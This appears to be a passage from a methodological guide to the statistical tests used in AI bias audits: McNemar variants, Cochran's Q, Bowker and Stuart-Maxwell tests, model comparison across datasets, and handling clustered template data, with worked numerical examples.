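| Continuity-corrected | Reduce the difference by 1 before squaring | 0.024 | 0.055 |
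| Exact binomial | Double the probability of a count as low as the smaller one | 0.023 | 0.053 |
| Mid-p | Exact p-value minus the probability of exactly the observed count | 0.016 | 0.035 |

The medical example comes from *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013). Only 22 of its 161 myeloma patients changed status after treatment. Two versions of the test give a p-value below 0.05, and two give a p-value above it.

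The exact test is conservative because the counts are whole numbers, so only certain p-values are possible. With 22 discordant pairs, a 17-to-5 split has an exact p-value of 0.017, and the next possible value is 0.052, for a 16-to-6 split. A test at the 5% level therefore gives a false alarm only 1.7% of the time. The mid-p version also counts the 16-to-6 split as significant, which raises the false-alarm rate to 5.2%. That is slightly too high, but the number of discordant pairs varies between audits, and for other numbers the rate is often below 5%.

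Fagerland and colleagues calculated the overall false-alarm rates in 9,595 scenarios. The scenarios combined 19 sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs, 101 success rates from 0 to 1, and five levels of association between the two outcomes. Instead of simulating data, they enumerated every possible result. They also calculated how many pairs each version needs for 80% power when the true difference is 25 percentage points, averaged over 15 settings:

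| Version | Average false-alarm rate | Highest rate | Scenarios above 5% | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 4.3% | 5.37% | 29% | 42 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.57% | None | 50 |
| Exact binomial | 2.0% | 3.67% | None | 49 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | None | 43 |

Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version in any situation, and the plain chi-squared version if slightly too many false alarms are acceptable. They advise against ever using the other two. The averages somewhat exaggerate how conservative all the versions are, because the scenarios include many success rates near 0 or 1, but the ranking was much the same throughout.

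StatsDirect's *McNemar Chi-square and Exact test for Matched Pairs*, a software help page, instead recommends an exact test. The exact test keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% in every case, whereas the evidence for mid-p covers only the scenarios that Fagerland and colleagues examined. An auditor who expects a legal challenge might want that guarantee. But a conservative test makes it easier for a biased model to pass, so mid-p is the better default for most audits.

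A common rule is to use the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and the corrected chi-squared test from 25 upwards. Van den Bulck and colleagues follow it, as does *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text. mlxtend also recommends the exact test below 25 and cites an online encyclopedia for the number. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both tests, and choosing between them hardly matters because the correction is meant to approximate the exact test. With 18 changes in one direction and 7 in the other, the exact p-value is 0.043 and the corrected one 0.046, while mid-p gives 0.029. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* has a rule that fits the evidence better, with mid-p below 20 discordant pairs and the uncorrected chi-squared test otherwise.

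### Assumptions

McNemar's test requires independent pairs, so ten reworded versions of one application do not count as ten pairs. Each decision must have one of two outcomes, and both decisions in a pair must concern the same application. If the model refuses to judge an application under one of the names, the pair is incomplete, and the auditor has to leave out the application or count the refusal as a rejection.

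The applications don't need to have the same chance of acceptance, because each one is compared with itself.

The chi-squared version also needs enough discordant pairs, however many pairs there are in total. With only four changes, all in one direction, it gives a p-value of 0.046, while the exact test gives 0.125. The exact test can reach significance at 0.05 only with at least six discordant pairs, and the mid-p version only with at least five.

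### Changes that cancel out

The null hypothesis of McNemar's test is that the two acceptance rates are equal. If the 44 discordant pairs had split evenly between the groups, both acceptance rates would have been 68% and p would have been 1, but the name would still have changed the decision on 11% of the applications. This might happen if the model accepted applications with A names more often for engineering jobs and those with B names more often for nursing jobs.

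The triage audit by Young and Matthews shows how much can cancel out in practice. For each model, they divided the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level by the number in which the man did, which is the same calculation as McNemar's odds ratio. The counts below are reconstructed from the published rates:

| Model | Pairs that changed | Less urgent for the woman | Less urgent for the man | Ratio | Net difference, as a share of all pairs |
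|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | about 630 | about 470 | 1.34 | 1.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | about 1,960 | about 2,130 | 0.92 | 1.8% |

Nemotron changed its answer almost four times as often as Gemini, but their net differences are almost equal in size and opposite in direction. A test of direction alone would miss most of how the two models differ.

The p-value can also be 1 in a small sample where many decisions changed. When Van den Bulck and colleagues relabelled young employees as older, GPT-4o-mini went from 15 correct explanations out of 44 to 14, with a p-value of 1. The exact test gives a p-value of 1 whenever the two counts of changes differ by one, whether they are 1 and 0 or 15 and 14. Many changes in both directions are unlikely here, because the model misread one particular range of work experience in 37 of 39 explanations, but the p-value doesn't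 rule them out.

*Instability Floors* includes a simulation of this problem with 300 clinical cases and one run per version. When the patient description raised the probability of an action by 10 percentage points in every case, McNemar's test detected the effect in 94% of simulations. When the description raised the probability in half of the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test gave a significant result in only 5% of simulations, about as often as by chance. About 12% of decisions changed in both situations.

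That suggests testing the number of changes instead of their direction. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, this needs no test, since every change is an effect of the name. Otherwise, some decisions would also change if the auditor ran the same version twice. *Instability Floors* derives how the two rates are related. For one application, let δ be the difference between its acceptance probabilities under the two names. The probability that the decisions differ is then

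Average probability of disagreement between two runs of the same version + δ²

If the model accepts an application 50% of the time under name A and 60% under name B, two runs with the same name disagree 49% of the time on average, and two runs with different names disagree 50% of the time. The 10-point difference in acceptance therefore adds only one point to the disagreement rate, which is very hard to detect.

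*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tests whether more than 5% of decisions change, assuming that errors in reading the model's answers could account for that many. With 44 changes in 400, the p-value would be below 0.0001 whatever their direction. But 5% is not always enough to allow for noise. *Instability Floors* measured disagreement between identical runs at 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, so an unstable model without any bias could easily fail this test.

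*When Names Change Verdicts* also compares the name swap with random word substitutions. It requires that in more than 55% of cases, the name swap changed the decision and at least one of 20 random substitutions did not. That standard is far too strict, because decisions that stay the same under the name swap can never count towards the 55%. A model that changed 11% of its decisions with the name, and none with random words, would score only 11%.

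Another option is to run the audit twice and look at the applications whose decision changed with the name both times. If the name has no effect and the runs are independent, the second change is as likely to go in the same direction as the first as in the opposite one. Suppose 20 applications change both times, and 18 of them change in the same direction in both runs. An exact binomial test gives a p-value of 0.0004, even if nine of the 18 favour A and nine favour B.

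### Three or more conditions: Cochran's Q

Suppose the model also judges the 400 applications with names from group C and accepts 260 of them:

| Accepted with names from | Applications |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 238 |
| A and B only | 12 |
| A and C only | 8 |
| B and C only | 8 |
| A only | 22 |
| B only | 6 |
| C only | 6 |
| None | 100 |

Cochran's Q tests the null hypothesis that all three acceptance rates are equal. Let T be the number of acceptances for a group, R the number of groups under which the model accepts a given application, and k the number of groups. Then

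Q = k(k − 1) × Σ(T − mean T)² / ΣR(k − R)

The totals of 280, 264 and 260 differ from their mean of 268 by 12, −4 and −8, and the squares of these differences add up to 224. An application that the model accepts under all the names, or none, adds zero to the denominator of Q, and the other 62 applications each add 2. Q is therefore 6 × 224/124, or 10.8, and with k − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom, p is 0.004.

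With two groups, the formula reduces to McNemar's uncorrected chi-squared statistic. With any number of groups, it gives the same result as a tie-corrected Friedman test on the zeros and ones. Like McNemar's test, the formula doesn't detect changes that leave the acceptance rates equal, because they have no effect on the numerator.

McNemar's test with Holm's correction can then compare the pairs of groups:

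| Pair | Changes in each direction | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 34 and 14 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| A and B | 30 and 14 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| B and C | 18 and 14 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The model favours A over each of the other groups, with no significant difference between B and C.

Q requires a zero or a one in every cell, so it cannot handle more than two labels directly, contrary to the description in the survey by Dror and colleagues. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) correctly describes it as a test for three or more classifiers, with a one for each correct prediction and a zero for each error. A multi-class task can be scored this way too, but the number of classes then does not affect the choice of test, so comparing two classifiers still requires McNemar's test even if there are ten possible labels.

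### Positive, neutral and negative labels

When decisions can take three or more labels, the 2 × 2 table becomes a larger square table, and two tests extend McNemar's test. The Stuart-Maxwell test checks whether each label is equally common under both conditions. Bowker's test checks whether changes between each pair of labels are equally frequent in both directions.

The documentation for Stata's *symmetry* command runs both on the opinions of 344 people who answered "agree", "disagree" or "unsure" on two occasions. Between the two, 56 people went from agreeing to disagreeing and 28 went the other way. The counts were 38 and 26 between "agree" and "unsure", and 31 and 47 between "disagree" and "unsure". Bowker's statistic applies McNemar's formula to each pair of labels and adds the results:

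28²/84 + 12²/64 + 16²/78 = 14.87

With three degrees of freedom, one for each pair of labels, p is 0.002. The Stuart-Maxwell statistic is 14.78 with two degrees of freedom, and p is 0.0006.

The two tests can also disagree. Suppose that replacing an A name with a B name turns 20 positive labels neutral, 20 neutral labels negative and 20 negative labels positive, with five changes in each of the opposite directions. Every label gains as many texts as it loses, so the Stuart-Maxwell p-value is 1, while Bowker's is below 0.0001. The Stuart-Maxwell test is the right one for checking whether one group gets more negative labels overall. Bowker's test can detect some patterns that cancel out in the totals, but it can't detect equal numbers of changes in both directions between the same two labels.

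An auditor needs to check which test the software runs. According to the documentation of statsmodels, a Python library, R's `mcnemar.test` function runs Bowker's test when the table is larger than 2 × 2.

Neither test uses the order of the labels, which matters for sentiment because neutral lies between positive and negative. *categorical data and contingency tables* recommends a separate test of marginal homogeneity for ordered categories. The sign test is a simple alternative. In another invented audit, these labels change when a B name replaces an A name:

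| Labels | Less positive with B | More positive with B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and neutral | 12 | 5 |
| Neutral and negative | 12 | 5 |
| Positive and negative | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **28** | **11** |

Bowker's test gives a p-value of 0.056, the Stuart-Maxwell test gives 0.025, and a sign test on the totals, in its chi-squared form, gives 0.006. The sign test is the most sensitive here because it tests only for a shift towards one end of the scale, while the other two test for several kinds of difference at once and so have less power to detect such a shift.

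### Turning scores into labels

When labels come from applying a cut-off to scores, an item's two labels differ only if the cut-off falls between its two scores, so most of the evidence in the scores can be lost. In the ten invented templates, no cut-off produces more than two discordant pairs between groups A and B, so McNemar's test could not detect the difference that the Wilcoxon test found. The direction of the difference also depends on the cut-off, since the only discordant pair favours A at 50 points and B at 45.

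*Methodological Considerations in the Recruitment and Analysis of Schizotypy Samples*, an article on personality research, cites an estimate that splitting a measure into high and low reduces power as much as discarding a third of the data. The loss can be much greater in a matched audit, because the gaps between groups are usually small compared with the spread between items. In a larger audit with normally distributed scores and the same spread and gaps as the ten templates, a cut-off in the middle of the scores would change about one label in eight. McNemar's test would then need roughly ten times as many templates as a paired t-test on the scores.

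The loss is greater if the cut-off is far from most of the scores, because few items are close enough to cross it. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* describes a similar effect for correlations, which shrink more when researchers split a variable further from its mean.

Reducing a scale to yes or no can also hide serious changes on one side of the threshold. *Instability Floors* records painkiller prescriptions on four levels but analyses only whether the model prescribed any opioid, so a change from a weak opioid to a strong one would count as no change.

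Converting scores to yes/no decisions can sometimes increase power. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* examines a rating of how well patients respond to lithium. In simulations where ratings were reliable at only one end of the scale, a suitable cut-off gave more power than the full scale. An auditor would need evidence that their own scores have this pattern before discarding them for this reason.

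Taking the majority label from several runs is also a form of thresholding. With five runs, the vote turns an acceptance probability of 5% into 0.1% and one of 15% into 2.7%, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to about 2.5. Near 50% the vote widens the gap, turning 45% and 55% into 41% and 59%. An auditor who wants to know how a system treats people should therefore use a majority vote only if the system itself uses one. Otherwise, the share of runs that end in acceptance can serve as a score for the Wilcoxon test.

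The cut-off should be the one the system uses in practice, or one the auditor fixes in advance. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer research, warns against trying several cut-offs and keeping the one with the smallest p-value. The cut-off can also determine who is in the audit. Van den Bulck and colleagues set theirs low to get enough rejected cases for the analysis. In the student dataset, they assigned remedial classes at a 10% predicted risk of failing, so their results include many students whom a higher cut-off would have left out.

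## Comparing two or more models

When an auditor compares models, the layout of the audit table depends on what is being compared. For accuracy on one test set, each row is a test item and each cell records whether a model got it right. For performance across many datasets or languages, each row is an entire dataset or language and each cell is a model's score on it. For bias, each row is again a test item, but each cell is the gap between two groups under one model.

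### Accuracy on one test set

McNemar's test compares two models' accuracy by counting the items that only one of them gets right. Suppose two models label the same 500 comments as toxic or harmless. The first model alone is right on 40 comments, the second alone is right on 22, and they are both right or both wrong on the other 438. The first model is 3.6 percentage points more accurate, and the 40-to-22 split gives a p-value of 0.022.

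*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) compares McNemar's test with four other tests for whether two learning algorithms differ in accuracy when data are scarce. A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns training data into a classifier.

| Test | Procedure | False alarms at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar | Train each algorithm once and compare errors on a separate test set | Never above 5% |
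| Difference of two proportions | The same, but treat the two error rates as independent | Above 5% in some simulations |
| Resampled t-test | Split the data at random 30 times and run a paired t-test on the 30 differences | Far above 5% |
| Cross-validated t-test | Divide the data into ten parts, test on each after training on the other nine, and run a paired t-test | Up to about 10% |
| 5×2 cv t-test | Halve the data five times, training on each half and testing on the other | Acceptable, except in some artificial cases |

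In the first simulations, Dietterich gave each algorithm a fixed probability of error on every item instead of training it. In one half of the population, algorithm A was wrong 5% of the time and algorithm B 15%. In the other half, the rates were reversed. Both algorithms therefore had an overall error rate of 10%, and any difference between them in a sample was due to chance. Other simulations had overall error rates of up to 40%.

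The resampled t-test failed because all 30 splits reuse the same items. If a sample contains more items from the half that suits A, A tends to win in split after split, and the t-test treats each win as new evidence. Adding more splits made false alarms more frequent.

The difference-of-proportions test gave too many false alarms because these algorithms tended to fail on different items, which makes the difference between their error rates vary more than the test assumes. With an overall error rate of 40%, its false-alarm rate works out at about 7%. The test is usually too cautious with matched data, because two models tend to fail on the same hard items.

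Dietterich then tested two real algorithms, a decision-tree program and a nearest-neighbour classifier, on three datasets, handicapping one algorithm so that their accuracies matched. Only the cross-validated t-test had a false-positive rate above 5%. The 5×2 cv test had slightly more power than McNemar's test but required ten training runs per algorithm. On a letter-recognition task, both tests detected a real difference of 10 percentage points only about a third of the time, with about 100 test items for McNemar's test.

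McNemar's test also doesn't measure how much the result would change with other training data or another random starting point, because it uses only one trained version of each algorithm. Adding test items doesn't fix this. An auditor comparing two released models doesn't need to measure that variation, but a claim that one training method produces less biased models than another requires several trained models per method.

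Language models add another source of variation because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation is typically larger than that due to the choice of questions. For two models that are each right about half the time on 164 questions, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach significance. Pairing the results by question lowers this to about 8 points, and averaging repeated answers to each question as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

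### Performance across datasets or languages

A model that outperforms another on one dataset may do worse on the next, even if both datasets are large. Demšar therefore treats the dataset as the unit of analysis, so 14 datasets give 14 observations. Repeated runs on a dataset make its score more reliable but don't add observations.

Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon test to the paired t-test here for three reasons. A two-point gain on an easy dataset may not be comparable to a two-point gain on a hard one. The t-test requires normally distributed differences unless a study has about 30 datasets, and studies rarely have that many. One dataset with an extreme result can also distort the average. The Wilcoxon test still gives larger differences more weight, but it ranks them instead of using their exact sizes.

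The worked example compares two versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets. One sets the minimum number of examples in a leaf (an end point of the tree) to zero, and the other tunes it. The measure is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Tuning improved the result on ten datasets, worsened it on two and made no difference on two. Demšar splits the zero differences between the two rank sums, which come to 93 and 12. The smaller sum is below the critical value of 21, so the difference is significant at the 5% level. Dropping the zero differences gives the same conclusion, with an exact p-value of 0.007.

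Demšar also runs a sign test, giving one of the two ties to each version. The tuned version then wins on 11 of 14 datasets, which is significant at the 5% level according to Demšar's table of two-sided critical values. But the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057. The table's values fit a one-sided test, so an auditor should compute the p-value instead of using the table.

Demšar objects to counting only the datasets on which one model is significantly better, as some researchers do, because this discards evidence. If model A beat model B on each of 1,000 datasets by a margin too small to be significant on any of them, the count would be zero to zero, although chance could hardly explain 1,000 wins in a row. An audit that counts only the languages with a significant result discards evidence in the same way.

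For three or more models, Demšar uses the Friedman test with the datasets as blocks. In the comparison of four decision-tree versions described earlier, the Friedman statistic was 9.28 (p-value about 0.03). Languages can serve as blocks instead of datasets, but translations of one test set share its peculiarities, so eight translations provide less evidence than eight separately written test sets.

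### The blocks in McBE

A Friedman result is hard to interpret if readers don't know what the blocks were. In *McBE*, Lan, Su and colleagues (2025) introduced a Chinese bias benchmark with 4,077 items in 12 categories, such as gender, region and health. They scored 11 models on five tasks from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean less bias. Their Friedman test for differences between the models gave a statistic of 84.27 and a p-value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁴, but they don't say what they used as blocks.

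The p-value fits ten degrees of freedom, as expected with 11 models. The Friedman statistic cannot exceed ten times the number of blocks, so there were at least nine blocks, and the five tasks cannot be the blocks. The blocks could be the 12 categories, with each model's scores averaged over the tasks. Kendall's W would be 0.70, meaning that the models rank in a similar order in most categories. The blocks could also be the 47 combinations of category and task for which all 11 models have scores. W would be 0.18, meaning that the order changes a lot from one combination to the next.

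For gender, religion and nationality alone, the published scores give a W of 0.75 when averaged over the tasks and 0.20 when the tasks are kept separate. Either choice could therefore have produced a statistic near 84, and the scores don't show which one was used.

If Lan and colleagues averaged over the tasks, missing scores are also a problem. One task needs the probabilities that a model assigns to sentences, which were unavailable for three models. Most of the other models scored highly on that task, which raises their averages. In the gender category, Qwen2.5-7B averages 72.1 over its five tasks and DeepSeek-V3 averages 69.9 over its four. On the four tasks that both completed, DeepSeek-V3 is ahead, 69.9 to 67.8.

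A significant difference in these scores also may not be a difference in bias. Two of the tasks measure whether a model prefers some versions of a sentence to others. The other three measure how well it classifies, explains and rates the bias in a sentence, so a model can do badly on them because it understands Chinese poorly. A weak model can do well on the preference tasks by choosing at random. On one of them, the smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 87.7 and the largest 77.1, which Lan and colleagues attribute to the small model's inconsistent choices.

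### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Two models can be equally accurate and still treat groups differently. Suppose the two halves of Dietterich's simulated population are men and women. Algorithm A makes three times as many errors for women as for men, and algorithm B does the reverse. A third algorithm that is wrong 10% of the time for each group has the same overall accuracy as the other two. There is no real difference in accuracy between any two of them for a McNemar test of correct answers to detect, although only the third has equal error rates for men and women.

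Equal error rates can hide bias if the errors are of different types. For example, a hiring model might wrongly reject 10% of the women and wrongly accept 10% of the men. An auditor should compare the groups on wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances separately.

With records of real people, the auditor cannot calculate a gap between groups for an individual, but can compare the two models' decisions about the same person. The auditor can score each decision 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, then subtract the second model's score from the first's for each person. A studentized permutation test can then compare the women's differences with the men's. If the first model's advantage is larger for men than for women, the two models have different accuracy gaps between the groups.

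### Significant for one model but not for the other

Suppose two models judge the 400 invented applications from the previous section. Model 1 has 30 discordant pairs favouring group A and 14 favouring group B, with a p-value of 0.016. Model 2 has 24 and 14, with a p-value of 0.10. These results alone do not show that model 1 is biased and model 2 is not, or that model 1 is more biased.

The acceptance rates for the two groups differ by 4 percentage points under model 1 and by 2.5 under model 2, so the gaps differ by 1.5 points. The standard errors of the gaps are 1.65 and 1.54 points. If the gaps are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference between them is √(1.65² + 1.54²), or about 2.3 points. The difference is about 0.7 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.5, so these results are not good evidence that one model has a larger gap than the other.

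The title of a 2006 paper sums up the error: *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. The error can also occur when results are far from the threshold. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 from two identical experiments. The estimates are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. Because both are uncertain, the difference between them is only about 1.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.28.

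The mistake is common in other fields. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies that could show whether a treatment affects males and females differently. Researchers tested the difference directly only 29% of the time. Otherwise, they most often noted that the effect was significant in one sex but not in the other.

Two models can both show statistically significant bias even if one is much more biased than the other. In a large audit, gaps of 1 point and 10 points can both have tiny p-values.

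### Testing the difference between two models' gaps

The direct way to compare bias in two models is the test described earlier for comparing bias across languages. The auditor computes each item's gap under both models, subtracts one gap from the other, and tests the differences. If the outputs are scores, the auditor uses the Wilcoxon test. For yes/no decisions, each gap is 1 if the model accepts only the version with the A name, −1 if it accepts only the version with the B name, and 0 otherwise. The differences are then whole numbers from −2 to 2, and with so few possible values, a permutation test is simpler.

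Item-level results matter because the two models' gaps may be correlated, which the published counts alone would not show. Suppose model 2 favours A in 24 of the 30 applications in which model 1 does, and both favour B in the same 14. The models then differ in only six applications, and model 1 favours A more in all six. The exact p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, although each model has the same counts as before.

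*An Empirical Comparison of Probability Models for Dependency Grammar*, a study of programs that analyse sentence structure, describes the permutation test simply. For each of 400 test sentences, the study randomly coloured one model's analysis red and the other's blue. It repeated this 10,000 times and counted how often the red and blue error rates differed by at least as much as the two models' did. If a single sentence had caused the whole difference, the random colours would have reproduced it half the time.

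For each item, the auditor randomly decides whether to swap the two models' names, keeping both versions of the item together. A swap reverses the sign of the difference between the models' gaps. The null hypothesis is that the two models respond to the group interchangeably.

Which model appears more biased can depend on the scale used to measure the gap. Suppose one model accepts 70% of applications with A names and 66% with B names, while a much stricter model accepts 4% and 2%. The first has the larger gap in percentage points (4 against 2), but the second accepts A names twice as often as B names. The odds ratio for acceptance is 1.2 for the first model and 2.0 for the second. Percentage points are better for estimating how many people a model affects, and odds ratios are better for comparing models with very different acceptance rates. Scores raise the same problem if one model gives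 more extreme scores than another for every text.

With three or more models, the auditor can compare the columns of gaps with the Friedman test, as with three or more languages.

### Signed and absolute gaps

Signed gaps are the right choice for testing whether one model favours a particular group more than another does. If both models favour A, the one with the larger signed gap is more biased. But if they favour different groups, a signed test can't show which is more biased. Suppose a second model reverses every gap in the ten invented templates, so that it favours B by 4.7 points on average. The signed gaps then differ by 9.4 points on average, with a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.014, even though the models are equally biased in opposite directions.

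To compare how biased two such models are, the auditor can reverse the signs of one model's gaps before subtracting. In this example, every difference is then zero. The method works if the auditor fixed the expected directions in advance or if each model clearly favours one group. If a model's direction is uncertain, choosing the sign from the same data makes its bias look larger.

An auditor who wants to know how much the group matters in either direction should compare absolute gaps, so that opposite gaps don't cancel out. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found that averages can mislead in a similar way when comparing languages. Averaged over ten models, the stereotype score was 0.536 in English and 0.506 in Hindi, where 0.5 means no preference. But scores for individual items in other languages were about as far from 0.5 as in English. The averages in those languages were closer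 to 0.5 partly because the models' preferences followed a different pattern, so a lower average did not show that the models were fairer.

Absolute values also pick up random variation, which Kumar estimated by rewording English items without changing the language or the meaning. The item-level changes had a standard deviation of 0.20, so with 360 items the average change would typically be about 0.008 from zero by chance alone. But the average absolute change would be about 0.16 by chance alone if the changes are normally distributed, and adding items would not lower it.

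To compare models' absolute gaps, the auditor needs a noise floor for each model. This can be the model's average absolute difference between prompts that mention the same group but differ slightly in wording. The auditor then subtracts it from the model's average absolute gap between groups.

### Comparing many models

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) used both signed and absolute measures for 24 models. They asked each model for help with gaining power or taking it from others, swapped the nationalities of the user and the person or group affected, and recorded whether the model refused. Their measure of bias is (b − c)/(b + c), where b and c count the changes towards and away from refusal. This formula gives 0.36 and 0.26 for the two invented models. It measures how one-sided the changes are but not how common they are, since three changes towards refusal and one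 away would give 0.5 however many requests were tested.

Because models might lean in opposite directions, Martorell and colleagues also took the absolute value for each model and subtracted the value expected by chance. That expected value rises as fewer decisions change, from about 0.12 for 44 changes to 0.25 for ten. When they swapped countries on the US and Chinese sides, the models' average was 0.14 above chance for requests that shift power. They detected no excess for the control requests, which models often refuse for other reasons.

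Martorell and colleagues also compared 12 models from US developers with 12 from Chinese developers. For a claim about developers in general, the model is the unit of analysis, so thousands more requests would not make up for having only a few models. They therefore treated the models as a sample and tested directly whether the bias differed between the two groups. They found no significant difference (p ≥ 0.43 for every type of request), and the bias had the same direction in both groups.

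## Checking that the observations are independent

All three tests assume that the rows of the audit table are independent, but template audits often break this assumption. One template produces many sentences, the same few names appear in all of them, and the auditor may run each prompt several times. Rows that share a template, a name or a prompt form a cluster, which holds less information than the same number of unrelated rows.

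### The cost of counting copies

Suppose the auditor sends each of the 400 invented applications with five pairs of names instead of one, and the model makes the same decisions for all five pairs. The 30 discordant pairs favouring group A become 150, and the 14 favouring group B become 70. McNemar's statistic rises from 5.8 to 80²/220 = 29.1, and p falls from 0.016 to 0.00000007. The 1,600 extra pairs add no information about how the model would treat other applications.

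The same thing happens with scores. If each of the ten gaps between groups A and B appears five times, the Wilcoxon p-value falls from 0.017 to 0.00000007 (both from the normal approximation).

In practice the copies are rarely exact. If each cluster holds m gaps and any two gaps in a cluster have correlation ρ, the true variance of the average gap is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance that the test assumes:

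| Gaps per cluster | Correlation | Variance multiplied by | False alarms at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 38% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 32% |

Even a weak correlation therefore matters when clusters are large. An auditor can estimate the multiplier by multiplying the variance of the cluster averages by m and dividing by the variance of the individual gaps. A result near 1 means that the gaps are nearly independent, and a result near m means that the gaps within each cluster are nearly identical.

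The independence assumption applies to the gaps between paired scores, not to the scores themselves. All sentences from a negative template may score low, but subtracting one score in a pair from the other removes that shared effect. The gaps are correlated if a template that favours group A with one pair of names also tends to favour it with the next.

### One value per template

The simplest remedy is to average the gaps in each cluster and test the averages. For yes/no decisions, each cluster's average is the share of acceptances under A names minus the share under B names, and the auditor can run a Wilcoxon test on these differences. For three or more groups, the auditor averages the scores for each combination of template and group, then runs the Friedman test on the averages.

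In their race comparison, Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged over the names for each combination of template and emotion word. The resulting 144 pairs came from only eleven templates, so if the template is the right unit, there were eleven observations. A Wilcoxon test on eleven averages cannot give a p-value below 2/2,048, or about 0.001, so it could not have reached their corrected threshold of about 0.0001. Eleven may be too strict a count, since a system's race gap could depend more on the emotion word than on the words around it. Their gender comparison is harder to defend, because it took eleven pairs from each of the same 144 combinations and counted all 1,584 as independent.

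Averaging gives every template equal weight, however many sentences it produced. It also deals with only one kind of cluster at a time, so after averaging over names, all the results still depend on the same names.

### Tests that keep clusters together

Some tests use every row but allow for the clusters. Rosner, Glynn and Lee (2006), in *The Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test for Paired Comparisons of Clustered Data*, adapted the signed-rank test for cases such as two eyes of one patient. The test ranks all the gaps by size as usual and gives each rank the sign of its gap. But it then treats the cluster as the thing that could have gone either way, so all the signs in a cluster flip together. If S is the sum of the signed ranks in one cluster, the test statistic is

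z = ΣS / √ΣS²

For the ten gaps copied five times, z is 2.41 and p is 0.016, close to the p of 0.017 from the original ten. *Wilcoxon Rank Tests for Clustered Data* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) provides an R package that runs tests of this kind. Jiang, He and colleagues (2017) warn against applying the standard versions to clustered data in *Wilcoxon Rank-Based Tests for Clustered Data with R Package clusrank*.

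Durkalski and colleagues published a similar extension of McNemar's test in 2003. For each application, let d be the number of name pairs that favour A minus the number that favour B, divided by the number of name pairs tried. The statistic is (Σd)²/Σd², which follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom when there are many applications. Unlike McNemar's statistic, it depends on how the changes are spread over the applications:

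| Where the 150 and 70 changes occur | McNemar | Clustered version | Clustered p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 applications with one change each | 29.1 | 29.1 | 0.00000007 |
| 50 applications with three changes towards A, 35 with two towards B | 29.1 | 10.8 | 0.001 |
| 44 applications with five changes each | 29.1 | 5.8 | 0.016 |

A permutation test can also account for dependence between name pairs from the same application, and it works with any measure of the gap. The auditor only has to swap the labels A and B for all of an application's name pairs together. With five identical copies, this gives a p-value of 0.023, the same as the exact McNemar test on the original 44 discordant pairs.

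None of these methods can make up for having few clusters. With five templates, the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.06, even if each template has a thousand sentences. The formulas for z and the clustered McNemar statistic are also approximations that need a few dozen clusters to be reliable.

Clusters of unequal size cause a further problem if their size is related to the gap. An auditor might write extra variants of the templates that looked most biased, or lose more rows to refusals in some templates than in others. Datta and Satten, in *A signed-rank test for clustered data*, simulated this and found that four existing signed-rank tests lost the correct false-alarm rate. Their own test kept it, because it is based on repeatedly drawing one pair from each cluster, so large clusters get no extra weight. The problem does not arise in an audit that fills every template with the same set of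 names, because the clusters are equal in size.

### New templates, new names or new runs

The unit of analysis determines what a result generalises to. Repeating the same prompts only shows how the model answers those prompts, while a claim about two groups of people usually has to hold for both new names and new sentences.

Suppose an audit puts five pairs of names into each of 100 templates, and the average gap over the 500 results is 2 points. The gap varies from template to template with a standard deviation of 5 points and from name pair to name pair with one of 3 points. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error then depends on the unit:

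| Analysis | Standard error | Average gap in standard errors | Result extends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 separate gaps | 0.32 | 6.3 | No clear population |
| One average per template | 0.53 | 3.8 | New templates, same names |
| One average per name pair | 1.35 | 1.5 | New names, same templates |
| Templates and names both vary | 1.44 | 1.4 | New templates and new names |

The gap is convincing for these five name pairs but not for the groups they represent. Using 1,000 templates would reduce the last standard error only to 1.35, while using 20 name pairs with the original 100 templates would reduce it to 0.84.

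A mixed-effects model can handle both sources of variation at once. It is a regression that treats the templates and the names as random draws from larger populations and estimates how much each contributes:

score = average + group effect + template effect + template's own group effect + name effect + remainder

The auditor wants to test the group effect. The template effect allows some sentences to score higher than others for every group. The fourth term allows the gap between the groups to differ from template to template. Auditors sometimes leave this term out, but the model then assumes that every template has the same underlying gap, which brings back the error of counting similar gaps as independent. For yes/no decisions, a logistic version of the model predicts the log-odds of acceptance.

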